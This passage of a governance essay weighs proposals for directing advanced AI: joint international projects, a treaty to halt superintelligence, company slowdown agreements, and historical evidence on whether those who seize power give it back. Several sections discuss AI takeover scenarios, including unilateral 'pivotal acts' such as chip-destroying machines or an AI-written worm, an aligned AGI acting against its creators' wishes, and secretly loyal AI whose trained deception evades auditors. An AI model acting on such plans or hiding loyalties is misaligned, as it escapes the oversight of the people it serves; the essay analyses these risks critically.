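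They would also have to know that the leading state was keeping its word. Belfield suggests advance notice of large training runs, checks on training data, sensors in data centres, interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps locks that two states have to open together. He isn't sure these would be enough.

It is also unclear why a state with a two-year lead would accept any limits. One reason is that its rivals might otherwise attack. The agreement Belfield prefers therefore probably depends partly on the threats he wants to avoid. He partly accepts this, and notes that deterrence and arms control arguably supported each other during the Cold War.

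### Two designs for a joint project

States could also run a single project together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes one modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a secure laboratory as the only place in the world where developing advanced AI would be legal.

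| | "Intelsat for AGI" | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, may join | Any country, perhaps starting with a group led by the US and China |
| Votes | US 52%; the other founders 15% together; 10% for all countries that follow the rules; 23% for sale, though companies that buy shares get no vote | No weights proposed |
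| Who approves uses | The US alone for most decisions; a two-thirds majority for major ones, such as when to deploy a model | No procedure proposed |
| How a member leaves | No exit clause, but members must agree permanent terms by 2045, or within five years of AGI if that is sooner | No exit clause |

With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide most questions alone in the organisation Forethought proposes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would hold 67%, so the United States would need nearly all of the other eight to agree, unless newer members made up the difference. In the main proposal, six of the nine founders must also consent.

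The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal omits this second condition. Without it, the United States could make every major decision alone if companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, because it would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%.

The list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not assigning it individual tasks. Once the members had approved a model, the United States could probably set it to work on each of the five defensive tasks by ordinary majority. This follows from the plan's aim, which Forethought describes as letting the United States run the project day to day, since other countries need meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions. That makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic, but much of the power in a decisive sequence lies in day-to-day choices about which task comes next.

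Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches, and engineers would encrypt the AI model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could unlock it unless two-thirds of them agreed. If these measures worked, they would do more than the votes to stop the United States from taking over the project.

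The philosopher Will MacAskill, who developed the plan, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that a power grab was the main worry about such a project. He defends the plan mainly as an improvement on a project run by the United States alone. He argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during this period, but that five are unlikely to all do so.

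If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five did would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But Forethought's plan gives one country a majority, so the relevant chance for ordinary decisions is still 20%. MacAskill argues more convincingly that the partners would write the AI's constitution together and would all want to stop it from helping an American leader seize power.

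According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a drawback of a consortium is that fewer countries would probably be able to resist it. If one country led alone, others could threaten war or withhold essential chip-making equipment until it gave them access to the AI. A consortium would have more military and economic power and could include the entire chip supply chain.

Intelsat is evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes but needed partners with another 12.5% for fourteen kinds of important decision. If members couldn't agree on a budget or a launch within 60 days, the United States needed only another 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply that together, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not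 block it. Permanent agreements capped the American share at 40% from 1973.

The United States had expected this. Its negotiators gave up later influence in return for a quick agreement and early control, when everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. A country whose AI was helping it build better AI might expect its lead to grow, and Forethought acknowledges that the country would then be less willing to make the same trade.

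MAGIC would go further in removing competitors. Its members would ban all other training runs above a limit (Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ calculations) and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and stop if they failed. They would work without an internet connection, possibly in Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

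Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that such tight security conflicts with open membership. They suggest that many countries could take part in the ban while few took part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up the right to build advanced AI while knowing little about the one project that continued. The proposal doesn't specify who would choose that project's tasks, so a few scientists and officials could end up directing it after the world's governments had closed every laboratory able to check their work. One critic also objected to exempting the consortium from the ban, arguing that if nobody knows how to build an AI above the limit safely, an international laboratory doesn't know either.

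### A treaty to build nothing

MIRI now supports a treaty that would postpone the decisive sequence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor smaller runs above 10²². As of 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times the 10²⁴ limit. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, into a monitored facility.

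Controls on chips would not work for long without controls on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. On MIRI's figures, 16 H100s have the capacity of between 48 and 160 home computers. At that rate, one home computer could do the work of all 16 chips after about five years (3⁵ is 243). The treaty would therefore also ban or control research that makes general AI more capable, and governments would have to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

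An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous agreement. A technical body under it would monitor the chips and update the limits. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but the others could use those months to make sure it kept no means of pursuing superintelligence. Members could also act against any state trying to build superintelligence, including one that had left the treaty or never signed it. They would start with measures such as sanctions and could, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

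The treaty needs a very powerful enforcer, and the two governments at its head represent only about a fifth of the world's people. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse some of the treaty's mechanisms for authoritarian ends, but reply that without a halt, between one and ten people could control superintelligence. The comparison favours the treaty, because a council that can forbid AI research has much less power than a group that can direct a superintelligence, and each of the council's two members can block the other. But the council would have power over the rest of the world for as long as the halt lasted, and its members are supposed to decide when the halt ends.

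Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project to develop AI as one condition for lifting the restrictions. States would then have to settle all the questions about votes and uses that MAGIC leaves open. A halt would give them much more time to do this, but they would still have to decide who should direct the AI.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for these proposals dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. In June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would license and inspect all other atomic work. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

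The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps, because it would have to admit inspectors and give up its own chance of a bomb while the United States kept its weapons and the knowledge of how to build more. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing ones first, with detailed controls to come later. The United States would not disarm in return for a promise it couldn't check.

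They also disagreed about punishment. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto penalties against a violator. The Soviet Union, usually outvoted at the United Nations, regarded its veto as protection against an American majority. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. Stalin had in any case ordered a crash programme to build a bomb the year before, and Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949.

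The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those who wanted to use it to force the Soviet Union to accept international control, by threatening war if necessary. This would have been something like a pivotal act with nuclear weapons. The US government did not do this, nor did it offer terms the Soviet Union would accept before the monopoly ended.

Forethought's plan could face the same objection that the Soviet Union made to majority rule. China could join, but only as a minority shareholder, while the United States held 52% of the votes. MIRI's treaty avoids this by giving China a veto, but the veto would weaken enforcement. If either government secretly broke the rules, it could presumably block the Council from finding against it, and the other would have to decide whether to act alone.

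Deciding who disarms first is easier if states sign before anyone has a superintelligence to give up. The United States would still lose its lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback. MIRI proposes reaching the full agreement in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They would then exchange information about large training runs and jointly test inspection methods before accepting binding limits. Neither would have to trust the other fully at the start, but the process would take time.

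### Three negotiations and the pace of AI

Belfield, the reader who answered Bensinger's warning about slow regulation, gave examples from arms control, including the Biological Weapons Convention and New START. New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and took about two years to negotiate and bring into force. The table adds Intelsat and shows how much the computing needed for a given AI ability would fall during each negotiation if it fell by a factor of three per year, the rate Scher and colleagues use.

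| Agreement | Proposal or first talks | Signature | Time | Fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, interim agreements | August 1962 | August 1964 | 2 years | 9-fold |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | 3 years 8 months | 56-fold |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | 1 year | 3-fold |

The two faster negotiations had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The New START negotiators could adapt inspection methods from the 1991 START I treaty. In the Intelsat talks, the United States excluded the Soviet Union, partly because it feared delays, and left the most difficult terms until later. The Biological Weapons Convention took longer even though it included no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A quick AI treaty without inspections would be dangerous, because honest members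 would stop the prohibited work while a cheat continued it.

AI has changed a great deal in four years, which is only slightly longer than it took to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention. Amodei (2026) observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

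Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. By those estimates, even a treaty negotiated as fast as New START would take longer than an American pause could safely last. If the two countries signed one, they would then have roughly two years to bring in everyone else.

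States have a good chance of agreeing in time only if they start well before the danger is obvious, when they have the least reason to make the sacrifices an agreement would require. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### An agreement among companies

AI companies could act sooner than governments, but agreeing among themselves to slow down may break the law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

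Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would require give customers less for their money. The plaintiffs hope to represent subscribers across the country.

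The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But their complaint cites a statement from July in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. If those employees are right, the law may allow companies to slow down only on their own, which is the hardest way for them to do it.

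Amodei had foreseen the problem. He suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies, or at least permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Even Amodei's waiver might not protect the companies from a suit like this one, because a waiver for conversations may not cover an agreement to slow down. The White House also seemed unlikely to help. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and, according to Fortune, described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

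Other critics distrust the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race. A pause that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader.

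An agreement of this kind would be far less drastic than a pivotal act, since the companies would restrain themselves rather than overpower anyone. But a handful of executives would still decide how fast a technology that affects everybody should advance. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, made much the same complaint about private agreements between powerful companies, and his clients say they would not object if the companies asked Congress for regulation or an exemption. In November, Amodei proposed principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily in the meantime.

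## Whether decisive power can be given up after use

Nearly every plan for directing a decisive sequence includes a promise that the power will end. Soares wants the team that ends the danger to hand back control of the future, Forethought would require its consortium to agree on permanent terms by 2045, and MIRI expects its treaty council to eventually lift the halt. Directors could make such a promise in good faith and still break it, because the same power would let them stay in control.

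### The power to impose one rule

Many of the pivotal acts that Yudkowsky discusses have a limited aim, such as restricting who may have powerful computers. Christiano objects in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that a laboratory would need overwhelming hard power to impose even this, and that the same power would let it "arbitrarily dictate a new world order". He thinks existing states would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence.

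Governments regard advanced chips as vital to their economies and armed forces, so a group that can take the chips away despite all-out resistance can presumably also get its way on anything governments would defend less fiercely. A device that only disables AI chips might be an exception, since it can't collect taxes or arrest anyone. But its owners could threaten to use it unless a government met other demands, and the threat would grow as economies came to depend on AI.

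A defender can fairly point out that directors able to dictate everything might not do so, and that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to rule the world. But other states can't see the directors' intentions, so they have to plan for what the directors could do, and they might attack the laboratory before it was ready. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. A believable promise to step down would therefore be useful even before the directors used their power, by giving states less reason to strike first.

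Persuading governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thinks it is much more likely than humanity's survival is on Yudkowsky's own estimates. To prefer force, someone would need extreme confidence about the details of politics. Christiano thinks that a person who knew far more about government might have that confidence, but that Yudkowsky doesn't. Christiano's comparison of the odds is effective against Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about survival by any route, but it is weaker against someone who thinks a small team could probably align its AI.

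### From destroying chips to governing

One reader of Critch's post asked what a team would do the day after it burned the world's chips. The reader thought this act would lead to permanent rule, because the team would have to keep stopping new chip factories, then hold off every army, and finally govern. Other readers suggested ways to avoid each step.

One proposal was to release microscopic machines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are extremely hard to eradicate. Nobody would then have to police the factories. The first reader replied that people would get around the machines' definition of a GPU, which seems likely, since engineers already run AI on several kinds of chip. The directors could let the machines accept updates, but whoever sent the updates would have lasting power over the world's computers. Without updates, the protection would weaken as chip designs changed, and nobody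 could correct a mistake in the definition.

The directors could instead use the delay to produce something lasting. They might turn researchers into software, as in Yudkowsky's example, and run them at a thousand times human speed, so that they could think about AI safety for 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. The first reader agreed that this might work, but pointed out that an AI with enough skill in neuroscience would have to be pretty general, and the team was hoping to do without a general AI. Other developers would also have to adopt whatever the researchers discovered, and the careless ones might refuse.

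The directors might not have to withstand armies if governments could not trace their attack. One reader imagined an AI spending a month finding flaws in Linux and in TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building AI, and then writing a worm like Stuxnet. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran's nuclear work, so the directors would probably have to attack again whenever developers repaired their software, and each attack would risk exposing them. Mass persuasion might also avoid a war, but a group that can change every electorate's beliefs about chips can also change how voters see the group itself.

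A more promising suggestion was a contract that developers sign beforehand. Each would agree to stop its project if the first developer to succeed asked, and to use its AI kindly if it succeeded first. The directors would need force only against those who refused to sign. If states signed too, the contract would resemble the treaties that Belfield and MIRI propose. But the losers would have to stop their projects first and then trust the winner to keep its promise.

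The least certain step in the argument is that a group able to withstand states would also govern them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear sites in more than a hundred countries without governing them. But the inspectors rely on governments to let them in and to punish violations, and directors who had just destroyed those governments' chips would probably not get the same help.

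If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that one act leads to governing is 0.8³, or about 51%. A person could therefore find every step likely and still be unsure about the outcome. However, the directors would already have lasting power after the first step, even if they never governed.

Christiano accepts that dangerous technologies may eventually require strong general agreements between states, and perhaps a strong world government. But he disputes the assumption that an AI laboratory is more likely to create one by taking over the world than states are through gradual political change or conflict.

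### When a promise to leave holds

Suppose the directors have promised to step down once the danger is over. If they stay, they gain G, but with probability p somebody punishes them and they lose L. If they care about nothing else, they keep the promise only when pL ≥ G.

Suppose the directors would gain 40 by staying in power and lose 100 if they were punished for it. Before the decisive act, there might be a 60% chance that courts, rivals or armies would punish them. Their expected loss from staying would be 60, more than the gain of 40, so they would leave. Once the act has disarmed everyone who could punish them, the chance might fall to 5% and the expected loss to 5, so the same people would stay. For them to keep their promise to leave, the chance of punishment would have to be at least 40%, or the penalty at least 800 if the chance remained 5%.

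| The directors' position | Expected loss from staying | Gain from staying | Do they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of punishment | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 5% chance of punishment | 5 | 40 | No |
| 60% chance of punishment, but they also expect to lose 30 if they leave | 60 | 70 | No |
| 5% chance of punishment, and power is worth only 3 to them | 5 | 3 | Yes |

In the third row, people whose hardware the directors destroyed want to prosecute them, so staying in power also protects the directors from prison. An amnesty would remove this reason to stay, but then nobody could punish them for the original act. The fourth row describes the sort of people Soares has in mind, who don't much want the power. Even they might change their minds, or successors who want to stay might replace them. If the chance of either happening were 3% each year, the chance of it happening at some point in twenty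 years would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) use a similar model for the leader of a successful coup. The leader can call elections and accept the median voter's preferred policy, which is worth t to the leader, or try to keep power, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The leader tries to keep power whenever the chance of success, β, is at least t. If t is 0.6, for example, the leader calls elections when β is 40% but not when it is 95%. Foreign donors can make elections more likely by cutting off aid, which lowers β.

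Their model also implies that fewer people will attempt a coup if they expect to have to hold elections afterwards, because they would gain less from it. A reliable way to end the directors' power might similarly discourage people who want that power for themselves, without discouraging those who only want to end the danger.

### Generals who promised elections

Soldiers who seize power often promise to return it, so coups provide some evidence of whether such promises are kept. Goemans and Marinov studied how soon countries held a competitive national election, with more than one party allowed and the leader's office at stake, after 210 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. Such an election followed within five years of 25% of the 167 coups from 1960 to 1990, and 74% of the 43 coups from 1991 to 2004.

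The coup leader was out of power after more than three-quarters of the post-coup elections in both periods. Multiplying the figures suggests, very roughly, that an election removed the coup leader within five years in 20% of the earlier cases and 56% of the later ones. Goemans and Marinov counted elections rather than promises, so their figures don't show what proportion of leaders kept their word. They credit much of the improvement to Western donors, because after the Cold War the countries that depended most on Western aid tended to hold elections sooner.

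Other researchers doubt that donors made the difference. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* describes research on 32 post-coup situations worldwide between 1989 and 2017. Juntas withdrew from executive power in half of them. In 12 cases studied more closely, dependence on aid had no discernible effect. The most important influence was whether the wider army would support the junta in staying, which depended on why the junta had seized power. Juntas that had acted against a threat to the country's territory or public order could generally count on the army's support. This is a problem for defenders of pivotal acts, who also appeal to a threat to survival.

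Public protest matters too. In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) studied countries worldwide from 1950 to 2019, using a democracy scale from −10 to 10. Among countries that weren't democracies, their model predicts that a successful coup lowers the score by about 1 point in the first year if there is no mass protest, but raises it by about 1.7 if it coincides with mass protest. When they include democracies, the predicted rise is only about 0.1. They argue that rulers offer reforms when they face a divided elite and a crowd that might overthrow them.

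The improvement of the 1990s didn't last. *The Return of Military Regimes* (Powell, 2024) reports that as many as half of the countries that had coups between 1990 and 2017 were democracies within three years, but that none of the African militaries that had taken power since 2021 had handed over to a civilian when Powell wrote. Index on Censorship lists eight successful African coups between 2021 and 2023, and reports that their leaders promised a return to civilian rule but then showed no interest in it. Eight cases from one continent are a small sample, but they are the most direct evidence here on whether people who seize power keep their promises to give it up.

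Whether soldiers hold elections after a coup may also depend on whom they overthrew. In *How to sell a coup*, Grewal and Kureshi (2018) use data on military regimes between 1946 and 2014 to argue that leaders who oust an elected government are less likely to hold elections afterwards, except when they have ties to US military aid. Directors who imposed a rule on the whole world would be overriding dozens of elected governments at once.

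### Emergency powers

If a government directed the sequence, a state of emergency might be a better comparison than a coup, because it begins with a lawful ruler and usually has legal limits. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual risk were 4% a year, it would be 7% during an emergency. Part of the difference may come from the crises themselves, or from leaders who already meant to weaken democracy and wanted an excuse.

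Natural disasters partly avoid this difficulty because governments don't cause earthquakes. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They found more deaths where the constitution gave leaders more emergency powers, though they had expected fewer. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

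Governments sometimes ignore the legal limits. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13%) as unlawful, and found autocracies more likely than democracies to break the rules. This figure doesn't measure how many emergencies outlast their cause, because a legislature can lawfully keep renewing a state of emergency that is no longer necessary.

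V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* gives the example of Hungary, where in March 2020 parliament allowed Viktor Orbán to rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament ended that arrangement in June, but the government declared a new emergency in November. South Korea is a more encouraging case. When the president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators voted against it within hours, after soldiers had failed to keep them out of the parliament building.

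### How AI directors differ from generals

Generals who seize power are rarely secure. Dahl and Gleditsch report that fewer than 70% of coup leaders are still in power the following year, fewer than half last two years, and fewer than a quarter last six. Generals who hold elections often do so because rivals have tanks, donors can withhold money, or their own soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Directors whose AI had disarmed every rival and replaced most of their staff would face much less of this pressure, so the record of coups may make their promises to give up power look more reliable than they are.

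But insecurity also gives generals a reason to cling to power. Dahl and Gleditsch cite an estimate that 36.6% of leaders who lose office by irregular means are in prison or dead within a year, compared with 2% of those who leave by regular means. Directors without dangerous rivals could arrange a safe departure, which would remove the extra disadvantage of leaving shown in the third row of the table. Their motives might also differ from those of generals, if they had acted only because they feared that AI would kill everyone. The record of coups could therefore understate the chance that directors would give up power.

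The pessimistic comparison seems stronger. Researchers disagree about donors, but both studies that looked at public pressure found that it mattered, and a decisive act would weaken that pressure. The optimistic comparison relies mainly on the directors' motives, which outsiders can't check before the act or do much about afterwards.

### Expiry dates

One remedy is to give the directors' authority a fixed end date, but the juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger show how this can fail. According to Koné and Zahar, in *Engaging with Sahelian Transitions*, all three countries extended their military leaders' mandates in 2025 without holding elections or setting a timetable for them. The leaders got another five years, with the possibility of more. Each country's transitional legislature approved the extension, which gave it a legal basis. The three governments had already left the regional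 bloc ECOWAS, freeing themselves from its sanctions.

An end date does little if the directors control whoever can extend it. A better rule would make the AI's permissions lapse unless independent outsiders renewed them. This would work only if the directors could not extend the deadline themselves or run a copy of the AI without one. Requiring extra approvals can also backfire. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that leaders were more likely to declare emergencies unlawfully where a second legislative chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because those who expected a refusal didn't ask.

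It is hard to choose a date for the directors' authority to end. If other developers could still build a dangerous AI on that date, even honest outsiders would have good reason to renew the authority. A series of renewals, each sensible when made, could keep the directors in power for fifty years.

### Destroying the capability

The directors could destroy their AI once it had done its work. States have occasionally given up weapons in this way. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990 and later let international inspectors check its records and its stock of enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but an AI model is a file, and nobody can prove that no copy exists. The engineers would also remember how they built it, and could probably rebuild it faster than the first time if they kept the computers.

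Dismantling the AI after use suits a sequence of tasks that can be completed, such as repairing the world's software or producing an alignment method that everyone adopts. It doesn't suit a ban on building chips, because someone has to keep enforcing the ban. If the directors destroyed the only AI able to enforce it, they would bring back the danger they had acted to prevent. They could hand enforcement to a weaker system that states were able to resist, but those states could then also defy the ban.

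### A fixed list of tasks

Designers might avoid relying on the directors' self-restraint by building an AI that carries out only a fixed list of tasks and refuses everything else. This would directly answer Christiano, because the power to impose one rule would no longer include the power to impose others. If the AI were built only to inspect data centres, for example, the directors could not use it to arrest their critics.

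The AI would have to refuse reliably even when its owners tried to retrain it. Anyone with the model and enough computing power could try this, so the restriction would probably delay abuse but not prevent it. A delay could still be valuable if other people noticed the attempt and were strong enough to respond.

Writing the list is also difficult, for the same reason that self-running machines would struggle to define a GPU. If the list names particular chips and methods, developers will design around it. If it tells the AI to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI by whatever means are necessary, it covers searches, surveillance and perhaps war. If the directors can amend the list, they regain their power, but if nobody can, the AI becomes something close to Bostrom's sovereign, with a permanent mandate that people can't correct. One participant in the discussion of Critch's post thought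 that an aligned AGI might carry out a pivotal act regardless of what its creators thought. That would take the decision away from the directors without giving it to the public.

### Naming the successor beforehand

Finally, the directors could announce before they act who will receive the power and how. After Guinea's coup in September 2021, its leader, Mamadi Doumbouya, pledged that neither he nor other soldiers would run for office. PBS's *Guinea's junta leader decides to run for president* reports that voters later approved a new constitution that let junta members run and lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. Doumbouya ran and won in December 2025. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema promised a swift return to civilian rule after his 2023 coup, then won an election in April 2025 with 94.9% of the vote. The African research institute ISS notes that the African Union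 forbids coup leaders to stand in such elections.

Both men had made promises specific enough for everyone to see when they broke them. Such specific promises are an advantage over Soares's plan, which leaves the choice of successor to the team. But publicity didn't give anyone the means to stop them. A successor would be in a stronger position if it already existed before the decisive act and the directors needed its cooperation, for instance because it owned the data centres where their AI ran. If the directors set up the successor only when they were ready to leave, they could delay doing so for as long as they liked.

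## Who can check the directors

Mamadi Doumbouya openly broke his promise in Guinea, and nobody could hold him to it. Most rulers are more constrained, because the soldiers, officials and workers they depend on can refuse, resign or warn others. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need this cooperation. They fear that a ruler with sufficiently capable AI would not need it.

### Why the number of helpers matters

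Suppose a seizure of power needs 1,000 people who understand what they are doing, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance of exposure falls to about 10%.

Human soldiers will probably join a coup if they expect the rest of the army to join, but they have good reason to stay loyal if they expect the others to. Davidson and colleagues think this is why mature democracies so rarely have military coups.

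A large workforce is also a weak check if its members don't know what they are working on. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, and most of them learned they had been enriching uranium for a bomb only when they heard about Hiroshima. The Manhattan Project needed all of them, but very few knew enough to object.

A sequence of bounded tasks can divide work in the same way. In the five defensive tasks, an engineer looking for software flaws and an analyst counting data centres would both do useful work, and neither would have an obvious reason to refuse. The same is true of an AI that receives one task at a time. If 1,000 people take part but only ten see the whole plan, only those ten can object to it, and the chance of exposure is again about 10%.

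### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make AI-enabled coups more likely. The first is institutions replacing their staff with AI loyal to their leaders. This could happen without anyone intending a coup, because leaders have real authority, managers may complain that extra ethical limits slow the work, and in a war there may be little time to argue. In one of their scenarios, developers train a military AI to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The AI could work well for years and fail only when the head of state gave an illegal order.

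An AI could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve an institution. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk here, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might notice. In April 2025 they thought deliberately trained deception was still basic and easy to discover, but they expected it to become much harder to detect. They also warned that outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

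A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI takes over the research, even most employees may lose access. Restricting a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, can be justified, but it also leaves fewer people able to check those who have access. For dangerous abilities, Davidson and colleagues recommend giving access to several independent groups that monitor one another.

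AI might weaken voters too. Governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens than governments funded by taxing them, and a government that could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies might also become less accountable.

All these dangers require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and the first two also require governments and armies to depend heavily on it. The directors of a decisive sequence might need less, because they want to settle one question rather than run a country.

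### Safeguards that a leader could remove

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their AI from helping with coups, enforce that rule technically, and give several independent groups enough information and power to step in. An army, for example, would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could command enough of it to seize power. Auditors would search for hidden loyalties with full access to the training data. Developers would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so others could tell if someone had altered it.

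They acknowledge that misuse may be hard to recognise in a single session. Lobbying, for example, is legal, and someone who wants to repair a software flaw has to find it first. They therefore recommend that companies keep records of how people use their AI and review those records for patterns, taking each user's job into account. To notice the plan behind the five defensive tasks, a reviewer would have to see all five together and know what the directors meant to do with the results. The reviewer would also need to report to someone other than the directors.

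A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some are difficult for one person to cancel, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. They also think that many potential coup leaders are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to have the means. This is a good reply about opportunists, but it doesn't apply to people who have planned for years to take decisive action because they expect everyone to die otherwise. Such people would see the safeguards as obstacles to saving the world and might work hard to remove them.

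### OpenAI's founders in 2017

AI companies have already had several disputes over who can overrule their leaders. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise billions of dollars. Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. OpenAI (2024) published the founders' emails during a legal fight with Musk.

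Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. He would appoint four of them, giving him a quarter of the votes on a board of 16. But all but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove a director, so any two could block a change. With four loyal appointees, Musk could have blocked any change to the board's membership even after he lost his majority.

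On 20 September two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they should have objected sooner. They said his terms offered "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but they thought his behaviour in the negotiation showed otherwise, and they feared he would keep it whatever his intentions were at the time. They wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it unwise to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. Pettit would agree, because he objects to the capacity to dominate even if it is never used.

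In 2017, Elon Musk argued that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever's greatest power was their ability to leave. They emailed him that they disagreed, because the company would be much more important than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. He left OpenAI early the next year.

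The check worked in that Musk didn't get control. Sutskever and Brockman could refuse him because he still needed them to build the AI. By their own reasoning, the same refusal would have had much less effect once the AI was nearly finished.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish and was trying to discredit a competitor, but the full email isn't entirely flattering to Sam Altman either. In it, Sutskever and Brockman also asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes how the struggle led to Altman getting the job.

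### The board that dismissed Altman

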